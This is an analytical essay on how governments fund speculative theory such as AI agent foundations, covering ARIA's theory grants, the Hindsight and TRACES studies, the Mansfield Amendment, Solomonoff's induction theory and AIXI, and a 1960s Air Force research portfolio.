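Seven of the 22 theory projects, including Kosoy's, are marked closed. The timing suggests that the change of direction did not end her grant. From the start, ARIA had committed to funding theory projects only until September 2025. Researchers who wanted to continue had to submit new proposals and compete with newcomers. ARIA planned to decide on the second phase in March 2025, months before it cancelled the machine learning award.

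The recipients' accounts fit this schedule. ALTER, which employed Kosoy as a subcontractor on the ARIA project, wrote at the end of 2024 that it did not know whether its contract income would continue past October 2025. Neither ALTER nor ARIA describes an early termination. The grant most likely ran out at the end of the first phase, though ARIA does not say whether Kosoy sought a second.

The list of closed projects doesn't suggest that ARIA was removing the most abstract work either. It includes a University of Edinburgh project on the "core representation" for the programme and another on neural network verification, while Corfield's philosophical project remains active.

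ALTER's reports are fairly positive. It had been "very excited" about ARIA's money when, it said, MIRI was moving away from mathematical research, and it later reported substantive progress. ALTER (2025) says that by mid-2025 Kosoy's group had become a separate organisation with new funding. Her colleague Alex Appel had presented a paper at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, and Kosoy had a journal paper on the way and a new preprint. One member of the group had left research in the area. ALTER also liked having contract income because, unlike its charitable grants, it was unrestricted and could fund activities such as lobbying for iodised salt in Israel.

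Public funding continued after the ARIA grant closed. ALTER (2026) says that "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy funding will support Kosoy's work until about the end of 2027. ALTER doesn't explain "AISI / ARIA", but it may refer to UK AISI's Alignment Project, since UK AISI lists ARIA among that project's backers. If so, Kosoy's research has also passed a selection process with five compulsory criteria and a review board. A year of government-funded work and papers that learning theorists could judge may have helped.

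Kosoy's public appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. In it she lists her group's main interests, which include traps, logical uncertainty, and a theory of how learners exploit the way complicated things are built from simpler parts. Traps were central to her agenda before ARIA was involved, so she had not given them up for the sake of the grant. Her interest in how things are built from parts resembles ARIA's, but it also belongs naturally to learning theory, and it is impossible to tell from one case which came first in her thinking.

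### Whether discretion helped

ARIA's theory grants show that a government can fund some agent foundations research on terms that let researchers change the question. It is harder to show that a panel would have rejected these projects. ARIA consulted internal and external technical reviewers but has not published their scores, so nobody can repeat Goldstein and Kearney's analysis of ARPA-E's reviewer scores for these grants. Most of the 22 projects belong to established areas of computer science and might well have won ordinary research council grants. The argument for discretion is strongest for Kosoy, Corfield and Capucci, who had no university post supporting this work. The ERC evidence suggests that panels penalise novelty more in applicants outside leading institutions, and ARPA-E's directors paid little attention to credentials.

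Dalrymple's thesis probably helped Kosoy more than Dalrymple's freedom to overrule reviewers did. It connected imprecise probability to a stated public goal, so even a sceptical reviewer could see why the programme might want it. If a general mathematics panel had asked the same reviewer whether infra-Bayesian agents were worth £245,000, the reviewer would have had much less basis for an answer.

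Within about two years the programme had a new director, a new thesis and a new emphasis on cybersecurity, which critics could cite against the model. The change hurt the machine learning and energy strands most, while theorists kept their contracts. The pressure on theorists came mainly from the original plan. ARIA had already told applicants in its April 2024 call that it would explore many ideas for a year, then concentrate on a single solution with a smaller budget. It later set September 2026 as the date for handing a full specification to the software teams.

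Later theorists have more reason to complain, because by May 2026 the theory call had closed and the tooling budget was fully committed. The call now open is for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. The programme ends in late 2027. A researcher with a new idea about idealised agents will have to wait until another director writes a programme thesis that requires it.

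## How governments have tried to measure the return on basic research

ARIA will eventually have to show what Britain got for its spending on Safeguarded AI. Officials can check a single grant against its milestones, but ministers and legislators want to know whether a whole programme was worth its cost, and with basic research that may take decades to become clear. In the 1960s American officials tried to measure the return on research by tracing finished inventions back to the work behind them. Two large studies did this within a few years of each other and reached almost opposite conclusions about research done for its own sake.

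### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from the about $10 billion it spent on research between 1945 and 1963. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with older ones that did the same job, and traced anything new back to the "events" that produced it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) defines an event as a novel idea together with the work done to examine or test it. The teams documented 710 events, and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

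Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research outside any programme serving an agency's mission.

The method made a low figure very likely. The teams ignored whatever the old and new systems had in common, so if two generations of missile both relied on Maxwell's equations, the equations did not count. They also left out work done before 1945. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected work done since the war would therefore not yet have reached a weapon.

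Sherwin and Isenson warned readers not to draw conclusions from their results about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole, and remarked that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. They thought that undirected science reaches engineers mostly through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, and said their results did not cast doubt on its value over 50 years or more.

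The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds the kind of research that had done badly in Hindsight, sponsored its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. For ferrites, which early computers used for memory, the history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in the study were "nonmission" research, and these events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

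| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, 710 events | Five innovations |
| How far back | To 1945 | To the 1850s in places |
| What counted | New ideas that the older system had not used | Major research and development events leading to the innovation |
| Share from undirected or nonmission research | 0.3% | About 70% |

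The difference in time window alone could explain much of the gap, although the two categories in the last row are not identical and weapons may draw on science differently than contraceptives do.

### The same discoveries in two windows

Suppose a satellite launched in 2000 carries a new radio that corrects its own errors. An investigator traces the radio back through nine events, all invented for this example:

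| Year | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | A mathematician classifies a family of finite structures | Undirected |
| 1958 | Another proves a limit on their size | Undirected |
| 1964 | A third connects them to geometry | Undirected |
| 1971 | A student finds a fast way to calculate with them | Undirected |
| 1977 | A logician simplifies the theory | Undirected |
| 1983 | An engineer uses them to correct errors in radio signals | Directed |
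| 1989 | A company puts the method on a chip | Technology |
| 1994 | A laboratory protects the chip from radiation | Technology |
| 1998 | A contractor fits the chip to the satellite's radio | Technology |

With a 20-year window, the investigator counts only the four events since 1980, and undirected research gets no credit. Extending the window to 50 years raises the count to nine events, and undirected research gets credit for five of them, or 56%. A finance minister might cut the mathematics budget or double it, depending on which figure they saw.

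The result also depends on what counts as one event. If the company made ten separate improvements to the chip and the investigator listed each of them, undirected research would account for five of 18 events, or 28%, even with the longer window. Hindsight's teams gave a minor manufacturing technique the same weight as a major discovery. A longer window isn't automatically fairer, since an investigator who looks back far enough can trace almost any invention to Newton.

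Neither study measured a return on investment. Both started from successes and so left out research that led nowhere. If 70 of 1,000 theoretical projects and 30 of 100 applied projects each produced one key event, theory would account for 70% of the events, as in TRACES, even though only 7% of theoretical projects contributed anything, compared with 30% of applied ones. Hindsight's investigators hoped to calculate the value gained per dollar of research but never managed to, partly because most of the weapons combined 100 or more recent advances that were worth little separately.

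Some of Hindsight's less famous findings are more encouraging for theorists. Information and filter theory was one of four groups of scientific events that mattered to many weapon systems. The people guiding that work knew in detail what problems engineers faced, though they were not designing a particular weapon. The investigators also found that when an important contribution came from outside the recognised experts, colleagues had typically known about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit, and the scientist had left the group and found new funding elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every scientific field needs several sources of funding. MIRI's supporters could reasonably cite this, although the investigators looked only at dissenters whose work later proved useful.

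Agent foundations falls between Hindsight's two categories of research. The investigators defined directed research as starting with a stated problem and ending with a report to whoever posed it, and undirected research as starting with observations and ending with a report to other scientists. Agent foundations researchers start with a practical problem, but they posed it themselves and report mostly to one another. No engineer is waiting for their answer, and Hindsight's investigators thought contact with engineers was critical to getting research used.

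### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress soon imposed its own relevance test. Section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1970, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield said he was concerned that universities had come to depend on the military. According to a 1970 report in Physics Today, he pointed out that the Defense Department was asking for $311 million for academic research, compared with the National Science Foundation's $277 million.

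The Defense Department gave its reviewers no common criteria, and they disagreed widely. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that Navy officials first disqualified five of 200 physics projects and then, on a second look, 47. Army headquarters reinstated half of the 28 current projects that its field offices had rejected. Reviewers readily disqualified pure mathematics, including work on Riemann surfaces and algebraic topology, and one project in mathematical theory that the Army had supported for 15 years.

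The armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The disqualified projects with fiscal 1970 funding accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2% of that year's research funds. A year later, according to Physics Today, Congress softened the wording to require only "potential" relevance and let the Secretary of Defense decide what qualified.

Yet military support for universities fell by much more than 2%. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that it dropped by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. The amendment can't fully explain the drop, since the political pressure was broader. Officials may also have become more cautious than the law required. *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, in Physics Today, describes the department applying the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover.

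Federal support for mathematics fell by about a third between the late 1960s and the start of the 1980s, according to David (1985) in *The Federal Support of Mathematics*. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Mathematics* names the amendment and cuts to fellowships among the causes of abrupt losses between 1968 and 1973. Some of these losses must have come before the amendment. Congress's auditor had welcomed a larger budget request for the National Science Foundation, partly to rescue projects the military had dropped. But Physics Today reported in 1984 that the foundation's own support for mathematics had then declined.

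Computer science did much better than mathematics. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, as DARPA was then called, interpreted the law broadly and disqualified nothing, not even a $9.6 million project on computer methods for behavioural science. Federal support for computer science later rose nearly tenfold from its 1976 level, to more than $500 million, according to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* Government statistics combined mathematics and computer science, so the growth of computing hid the decline of mathematics for years. A single government total for AI safety could hide a decline in agent foundations in the same way.

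Gross and colleagues also found that defence patents that drew on science initially increased in the technologies most exposed to the cuts, perhaps because many young scientists had moved to industry. These patents then went into a long decline. An official who evaluated the policy after only a few years might have called it a success.

### Annual reports and the National Academies' advice

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 made every US federal agency set goals for at least five years ahead, turn them into annual targets, and report each year on whether it had met them. This works well for an applied programme, such as one to make solar power cheaper, which can report the cost of a solar cell every year, but a mathematics programme has no comparable number to report.

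National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) gives the advice of a committee of scientists and engineers on how to comply. Some people had told the committee that agencies could measure the useful results of basic research annually. Others thought agencies could only go through the motions, for instance by listing their 100 best discoveries of the year. The committee rejected both views. Nobody evaluating research on atomic structure in the 1930s could have foreseen satellite navigation, which depends on it, but they could have seen that the work was excellent. The committee therefore recommended that agencies judge basic research by three things while it is under way:

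- **Quality:** specialists compare the work with other research in the field.
- **Relevance:** potential users and experts from related fields judge whether the subject could matter to the agency's mission.
- **Leadership:** an international panel judges how the country's research compares with the best in the world.

Agencies should look for practical benefits only in retrospect, over decades and across many programmes, because some programmes will never produce any. The committee warned that judging basic research by its short-term relevance would be "extremely destructive". Its claim that quality, relevance and leadership predict eventual usefulness is less well supported, because it relied heavily on examples such as satellite navigation, which, like those in TRACES, begin with a success.

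Recent American policy gives officials more reason to ask for visible results. An August 2025 executive order told agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants, and called for clear benchmarks of success. A May 2025 order listed falsifiable hypotheses as one mark of good science. Experiments can't falsify a definition of an ideal reasoner, although a proof can show that nothing satisfies it.

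In 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, proposed revising its guidance on federal grants. *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, defends research grants with figures for what universities passed on to industry between 1996 and 2020, including 162,000 patents, 21,000 start-ups and more than 200 drugs and vaccines. Agent foundations research would add almost nothing to these totals, because theorems can't be patented.

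Britain judges university research mainly through the Research Excellence Framework, which helps determine how much general funding each university receives. In the 2021 exercise, a quarter of the score was for effects outside academia, and the research behind those effects had to date from 2000 or later, roughly the same window Hindsight used. The quality of publications counted for more, so a theorist with good papers could still help their department. The exercise due in 2029 keeps a quarter of the score for engagement and impact.

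### Agent foundations under the three tests

A government that had funded agent foundations for five years could try to evaluate it as the National Academies recommend.

Quality would be the most straightforward test to apply to individual results. Specialists from neighbouring fields would probably rate some results highly and many as ordinary, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did in 2016. They would have more trouble judging the choice of definitions. The committee also wanted panels to balance the most knowledgeable people with the most independent ones, which is hard in such a small field.

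The government would learn very little from knowing that its country led the world in this kind of research. World leadership is good evidence of value only if many capable people are competing in the field. A country could become a world leader in natural abstractions by hiring three people and lose its position when two of them left, whereas the committee assumed that a country gets ahead in a field by building up people and facilities over many years.

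The decision would therefore depend on relevance. The committee's example is an energy department that wants cheaper solar power and so funds basic research on how materials convert sunlight into electricity. Nobody knows what the research will find, but it is clearly relevant because solar cells are made of such materials. People do not agree that advanced AI systems will have the problems that agent foundations researchers study in ideal agents. The potential users of this research are AI developers and government safety institutes. A panel of them might well divide as Soares and Open Philanthropy's advisors did, so an agency could get either verdict by choosing who sits on the panel.

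A government could still learn something from a relevance review by asking developers narrower questions, such as whether they had encountered the problem a theorem addresses, or whether a definition had changed how they designed an experiment. If nobody outside the field had found a use for any of its concepts after five years, that would be a bad sign, though Hindsight's figures suggest that five years is early to judge.

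### If there is no time to wait

Someone who accepts the arguments for long windows may still think they do not apply to alignment theory, because many people in AI safety expect transformative AI within years. If they are right, a theory that becomes useful in 2060 will come too late to influence how people build that AI.

The force of this objection depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how long theory takes. Suppose the chance that it arrives in any given year, if it has not already, is *h*. The chance that research which needs *t* years to become useful will be ready in time is then

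(1 − *h*)^*t*

| Years until the research is useful | *h* = 3% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 59% | 33% |
| 9 | 76% | 39% | 13% |
| 20 | 54% | 12% | 1% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.5% | Almost nil |

The three columns correspond to even odds of transformative AI within about 23, 7 and 3 years. Nine years is roughly how long directed basic research took in Hindsight, and 20 is the low end for the slower undirected work. If the chance of transformative AI is 10% a year, the directed research is about three times as likely to be ready in time. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against curiosity-driven mathematics than against theory aimed at a known problem. But Hindsight's nine years came from weapons programmes whose engineers were keen to use the results. Logical induction is already ten years old and has no obvious engineering use.

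Proving theorems was only part of what took so long in the past. Scientists also had to find the right questions, and engineers had to hear about the results and fit them into large systems. Supporters of theory can argue that AI will shorten the delay, since it already speeds up proofs. It may speed up the other steps too, but probably not by as much.

Another reply is that the arrival of transformative AI may not be a deadline for the theory. If the first such systems are safe enough to work with, people could use them to finish it before building anything more powerful. In that case, researchers should spend the time they have working out which questions to give the AI. That would justify a few years of support for agent foundations now, but hardly a 20-year programme. This plan also relies on AI systems to do work that MIRI, in its original agenda, treated as unsafe to delegate.

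Nobody knows the timeline. A 12% chance of being ready in time would be poor odds for a government's only safety project, but it could be acceptable for a small part of a large budget if the theory would be very valuable when it did arrive in time. That value is disputed, and even then, spending the money on experiments with current models might do more good.

Short timelines also undermine the National Academies' method of accountability. The committee could tell agencies to be patient because someone would eventually review whether the research had paid off. If transformative AI is seven years away, a funder will have to make its main decisions long before that review, using current judgements of relevance, on which experts disagree.

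## Theories of inference, decision and agency that governments have paid for

Governments have paid for work very close to agent foundations before. From the late 1950s the US Air Force supported Ray Solomonoff, who had no university post, while he worked out a general theory of how to learn from evidence. Marcus Hutter later used that theory to define AIXI, the ideal agent from which Kosoy's agenda starts. The Air Force office that funded Solomonoff also published a list of its other projects, so readers can check how the less famous ones turned out.

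### Solomonoff's prior

Someone who sees the sequence 010101 will probably expect a 0 next, but any continuation is logically possible. Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Using it requires starting probabilities, which statisticians call a prior. Solomonoff's teacher at Chicago, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, had looked for a prior based on logic alone. Solomonoff wanted one that would work for any kind of data.

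His idea was to imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and to feed it coin tosses instead of a program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the modern formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p that makes the computer print x, and |p| is the number of bits the computer has read by the time it does so. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because one more coin toss has to come out right. Short programs therefore count for most, which is a precise form of Occam's razor, but longer programs that fit the data still count for something. Once the reasoner has seen x, the probability that y comes next is

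M(xy) / M(x)

Suppose only three programs print 010101. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other two are 8 bits long, and both print 010101 followed by only 1s. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/256, so the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is 8/10, or 80%.

With a real universal computer, infinitely many programs fit any data, and nobody can calculate M exactly. A program that has printed nothing for a year might still print x tomorrow, and no general method can rule that out. Running more programs for longer gives better estimates, but they are always too low.

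A program that is short in one computer's language may be long in another's, so the theory can be criticized for depending on an arbitrary choice of computer. Solomonoff showed that this choice has a limited effect. If one universal computer needs a 100-bit translation program to imitate another, its probabilities are never less than 2^(−100) times the other's. That allows an enormous difference, but the limit does not grow with the amount of data.

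In 1978 Solomonoff proved the theorem that best justifies his method. If the data come from a random process that a computer could simulate, the expected squared errors of M's predictions add up to a finite total, however long the sequence runs. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence that alternates between coin tosses and the binary digits of π. M's predicted probabilities approach one half for the tosses and come close to one for the correct digits.

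### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's ideal predictor predicts the digits of π correctly because one of its programs computes π and it has unlimited time to run that program. It therefore has no logical uncertainty, the problem that Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to address.

AIXI adds choices to Solomonoff's predictions. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a numerical reward r. If it will act for m steps in all, then at step k it chooses the action aₖ that maximises

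Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−|q|) ]

Σ(e) means summing over all possible percepts, and max(a) means taking the best available action. Each q is a program for a possible world that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The last sum covers every q that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. The agent therefore weighs possible worlds as Solomonoff weighed explanations, and plans on the assumption that it will also choose the best available action at each later step.

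In a one-step example, an agent has two buttons and could be in either of two worlds. In the first, a 5-bit program, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives none. In the second, a 7-bit program, A gives none and B gives a reward of 10. Button A scores 1 × 1/32, or about 0.03, and button B scores 10 × 1/128, or about 0.08. AIXI presses B, although the first world is four times as likely.

None of these worlds contains AIXI itself. Each q takes in the agent's actions from outside and could not include the process that chooses them, because q is a program and no program can compute AIXI's choices. AIXI therefore plans as though it will go on choosing until step m, whatever happens to its hardware. A robot designed this way would have no proper way to consider that its own computer is in the room and can be unplugged. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" for the problem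 of what should replace AIXI in such a robot. Much of agent foundations thus starts from the assumptions that Solomonoff and Hutter made for convenience.

### How Solomonoff got Air Force money

Solomonoff had a master's degree in physics and had spent most of the 1950s working half-time in the electronics industry. He had published three papers on neural networks, two of them with the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, and in 1956 he attended the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. His paper from that summer reached Calvin Mooers, who ran Zator, a tiny information retrieval company.

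Mooers offered to find Ray Solomonoff money for "a program of purely speculative thinking", according to a memoir by Solomonoff's widow, Grace Solomonoff (*Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, 2026). The funder would be interested in information retrieval, but Mooers wrote that he wanted the thinking to be unrestricted and expected the two subjects to converge eventually. Mooers won a government contract, and Solomonoff joined Zator full time in about 1958.

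Zator published Solomonoff's *A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* in February 1960 and a revision that November. The bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* gives an Air Force contract number for the revision. Gács and Vitányi say the report went to every Air Force contractor even vaguely interested in the subject.

A referee could have found many faults in the report. Gács and Vitányi describe it as groping towards the right formula. In one version the weights added up to infinity, and Solomonoff fixed this with an arbitrary correction. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who later put the theory on a firm footing, found its informal style difficult. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, drew attention to the work in 1961, but few others seem to have noticed it until Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, began citing it in 1968. Solomonoff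 had a few strong admirers while most people were indifferent, much like the divisive applicants whom funders reject when they average reviewers' scores.

The theory the Air Force funded was important, but others would perhaps have developed it anyway. Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions independently in 1963 and 1964, starting from the study of randomness, and Gregory Chaitin did so soon afterwards. Solomonoff was several years ahead of everyone else on the prior itself. Jorma Rissanen also credited Solomonoff's work as the basis for the minimum description length principle, a practical statistical method that prefers the model giving the shortest description of the data. Funding Solomonoff probably brought these ideas forward by a few years. Agent foundations researchers deliberately choose problems that few others study, so someone else is less likely to reach the same results independently.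 Getting results a few years earlier would also matter more in agent foundations if transformative AI is close.

### The rest of the portfolio

One success is weak evidence about whether such funding is wise, because people remember the theories that worked. A fairer test is to look at everything the same officials supported at the same time. Rowena Swanson, acting director of the Air Force directorate that was then funding Solomonoff, described all 68 of its projects in *Information Sciences 1965* (1966).

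The directorate spent about $1 million a year, mostly in awards of $25,000 to $35,000. In today's money that is roughly $260,000 to $370,000 each, close to the average size of ARIA's theory grants. Fourteen entries come under "theoretical foundations". Two of them describe the same project before and after it moved between universities, which leaves 13:

| Leader | Where | Subject | What came of it |
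|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Solomonoff | Rockford Research, formerly Zator | Inductive inference | A founding contribution to algorithmic information theory |
| Mark Gold | Stanford | A formal theory of intelligent activity | A founding idea of formal learning theory |
| Richard Jeffrey | City College, New York | Finite-state machines | *The Logic of Decision*, a standard work on decision theory |
| Raymond Smullyan | Yeshiva University | Simpler proofs in logic | A widely used textbook and proof method |
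| Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam | Yeshiva, then New York University | Algorithms and proof | Solid results in mathematical logic |
| Bruce Kallick | Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute | Theorem proving by computer | Modest improvements to existing methods |
| Gotthard Günther | University of Illinois | Many-valued logic for self-reflecting systems | A small following outside mainstream logic |
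| Jerome Rothstein | LFE Electronics | Entropy and organisation | Little influence on AI |
| Edward Bastin | Cambridge Language Research Unit | Hierarchies in physical information systems | Little influence on information science |
| Frank Cannonito | Hughes Aircraft | Algebra for information retrieval | Little influence on retrieval |
| Richard Reiss | General Precision | Axioms for the psychology of association | Little influence |
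| John Randolph | University of Rochester | Self-repairing networks | Little influence |
| Alfred Stern | Wayne State University | A brain model in three-valued logic | Little influence |

By this rough count, four or five of the 13 projects had a lasting effect. The directorate is included here only because it funded Solomonoff, so it is fairer to leave him out and count three or four of 12. That is still a high rate for speculative theory, and all 13 projects together cost perhaps $4 million a year in today's money. The theory of computation was young in 1965, and well-trained logicians could find important results in it quite quickly. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of agent foundations is about whether it offers similar opportunities.

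Some of the successes are closely related to agent foundations. Gold asked when a learner who sees one example sentence after another can work out a language's grammar. His standard, "identification in the limit", requires that the learner's guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar, though the learner may never know that this has happened. Users of logical induction are similarly unsure when to trust its prices.

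Jeffrey's theory of decision is even closer. It values an act A by averaging over the possible states of the world S:

value(A) = Σ P(S | A) × value(A and S)

An agent using this rule assigns probabilities to its own acts as well as to everything else in the world, so unlike AIXI, it treats itself as part of its environment. But if the agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) is zero and P(S | A) is undefined, so the agent cannot use the rule to work out what A would have achieved. The agent choosing between five and ten dollars has a similar problem when it reasons about a choice it does not make.

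Jeffrey's grant was officially for research on finite-state machines. Swanson lists *The Logic of Decision* among the grant's publications and remarks, without apparent disapproval, that some of Jeffrey's results were "basically philosophical". The grant was probably only partly responsible for the book, since Jeffrey had presented a paper on new foundations for decision theory at a congress in the summer of 1964, a year before the book came out.

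The portfolio also included work by Lawrence Fogel and two colleagues at a San Diego company, who were developing programs that evolved models of their surroundings through mutation and selection. They aimed to build "conscious automata" that would model both the environment and themselves. The evolutionary method became a recognised branch of computing, but the self-modelling agent remained an aspiration.

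Some of the failures were very odd. Rothstein argued that no computer program can produce intelligent behaviour, a claim that looks less plausible now. Stern's main result for 1965 was a program that simulated a 40-by-40 grid for his model brain to inhabit. The office was still funding Günther in 1968, along with Davis and Smullyan, so it was patient with weak lines of work as well as strong ones. An official with wide discretion to fund agent foundations should expect some projects like these, and may find it hard to identify them at the time.

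These were also successes as theory, which is an easier standard than the one alignment researchers set themselves. In 1968 the same Air Force office paid for a month-long seminar at the Stanford Research Institute on the gap between theory and practice in computing. The organisers thought that theories of automata and formal languages had been of no significant use in designing computer systems, according to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Information Sciences--1968* (1969). Engineers later found uses for them, for instance in checking chip designs. But a funder who wanted safer AI within ten years could support many theories as good as Gold's and still get nothing it could use in time.

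### The subject, the credentials or the patron

Solomonoff's subject helped him get funded only after Mooers had linked it to something the Air Force already wanted. Swanson explains that in the late 1950s the programme had a much smaller budget and concentrated on library problems such as indexing. A proposal from an information retrieval company fitted that programme better than a proposal for a universal theory of induction would have. ALTER helped Kosoy in a somewhat similar way by employing her on the ARIA project. An intermediary like this may help a theorist without an institution more than a better-written proposal would.

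By 1965 the directorate had moved closer to Solomonoff's interests. Its mission was still to make information science useful to the future Air Force, but Swanson also wrote that it was sponsoring pioneering work on the "logical foundations" of intelligent systems. That description was broad enough to cover Günther, Jeffrey and Stern, so it can't have helped much in choosing between proposals.

Academic credentials were not essential either. Six of the 13 projects were at companies or research organisations outside the universities, and Swanson gives at least five of the leaders, including Solomonoff, the title "Mr" rather than "Dr". She doesn't list rejected proposals, so people without university posts may still have been less likely to win money. Credentials do seem to have predicted results, since four of the seven university projects had a lasting effect, compared with one of the other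 six, Solomonoff's. The sample is tiny, but it gives some support to panels that favour applicants with an academic record, although such panels can miss work like Solomonoff's.

The officials' freedom to choose projects best explains the funding. The directorate's staff made the selections themselves, apparently with some advice from experts. Swanson writes that a few large projects would have meant less paperwork, but that the staff preferred studies of basic principles, which often needed only one person or a small team. Most awards lasted a year at a time, though she thought long-term support was desirable where results would be slow. The directorate also kept funding Gold's project at a small institute after he left Stanford, and Smullyan's when he changed universities.

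Swanson was also unusually relaxed about measuring success. She counted 144 papers for the year but called publication only one of many factors in judging a project. She left out the projects' dates so that readers would not take the end of a grant as a judgment on the work. She thought half-baked ideas and negative results could be as useful as neat tables of data, and regretted that researchers so rarely published them. A funder with these views would suit a preparadigmatic field but not a legislature that wanted proof of results.

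Solomonoff's later career is further evidence that the patron mattered most. Gács and Vitányi write that public anger over the Vietnam War led the government to end military funding of civilian research in 1968, after which Zator's successor failed and Solomonoff lost his job. That account is too simple, because the Air Force office still had 65 active awards in information science that year and the Mansfield Amendment came later. But by then the office was describing its purpose more narrowly, in terms of Air Force libraries and technical needs such as reconnaissance and communications. It promised that Davis's research in pure logic would greatly reduce the running time of scientific programs, a claim with no obvious connection to the results it had just described.

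Solomonoff kept working on the same subject after 1970, and his reputation was growing, since Kolmogorov had started to cite him. Yet Grace Solomonoff writes that he never had government funding again. She also mentions "technology grants" to his one-man company without naming their source, and she does not say how often he applied for public money, so the comparison with the years before 1970 is suggestive at best.

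A peer review panel would have been a doubtful alternative for Solomonoff, because most leading AI researchers of the period favoured logic over probability. At a panel discussion at a major AI conference in 1984, every speaker but one thought probability a misguided or inadequate way to represent uncertainty, according to the organisers of a workshop held in protest the following year. Reviewers who shared that view would probably have rejected his proposals in the 1970s. Most of the field later abandoned it, and probability is now basic to machine learning.

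Ordinary research grants did eventually support work on Solomonoff's theory. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Ming Li, 1989) acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and Canada's natural sciences research council. A later version by Li and Vitanyi acknowledges the same funders. By then the theory was almost 30 years old and had precise definitions, a convergence theorem and a community of mathematicians who could referee new work. Investigator-led grants suited it once it had become a normal branch of mathematics, but Solomonoff had needed a different kind of funder to start it.

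The directorate's whole budget would be about $10 million a year in today's money, well within what governments now spend on AI safety. Critics may still object that post-war defence budgets were unusually generous and that no government will fund research in this way again. The Defense Department's overall research budget probably mattered more than the directorate's own. It had been more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million programme could support a few strange projects without attracting much attention. A dedicated government fund for alignment is much more conspicuous. Even if it matched the Air Force's record, with a third of its theory projects producing something of lasting value, ministers would still have to defend the rest.

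## Whether public money changes what a speculative field studies

The Air Force funded Solomonoff's theory of induction without changing its subject. In January 2022, people in AI safety disagreed about whether funding from NSF, the US science funder, would change what their field studied. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator, a programme with about $12.5 million to spend. In *Action* (2022), Evan Murphy urged researchers to send coordinated replies proposing AI safety.

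### The 2022 dispute over NSF

Murphy had some evidence that this could work. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who helped start the campaign, recalled that a group had answered an earlier request in the same way. NSF had then chosen disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021, which brought in $9 million, including money for her own research. She thought even a failed campaign might win over the programme managers who read the replies, and that new grants would draw people into the field. Murphy added that the federal government's 2019 AI research plan already mentioned badly specified goals and long-term value alignment.

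A commenter called Larks doubted that the money would go to the right people. At least four groups of donors were already struggling to find enough good applicants, even though they had expert advisers, short forms and quick decisions, whereas NSF took more than six months. Larks expected good safety researchers to stay with the donors, leaving NSF's grants to academics in related fields who could redescribe their existing work as "safety". NSF's reviewers might have impressive qualifications but no deep understanding of the problem. However, Larks accepted that NSF's support would raise the field's prestige.

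Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much discussion of agent foundations, went further and said NSF's involvement was probably harmful on balance. He had talked to several people in AI alignment and related organisations who had taken government money, and he thought all of them regretted it because it had distorted their research. He believed funders like NSF had derailed other fields, including nanotechnology. He also worried, more tentatively, that prestigious research on the dangers of very capable AI could speed up a race to build it.

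Habryka called this a very rough outline and did not name the recipients or describe their grants. People who regret a grant are also more likely to talk about it than people who were content with one. His report is therefore a reason to look for distortion, but it is weak evidence of how common distortion is.

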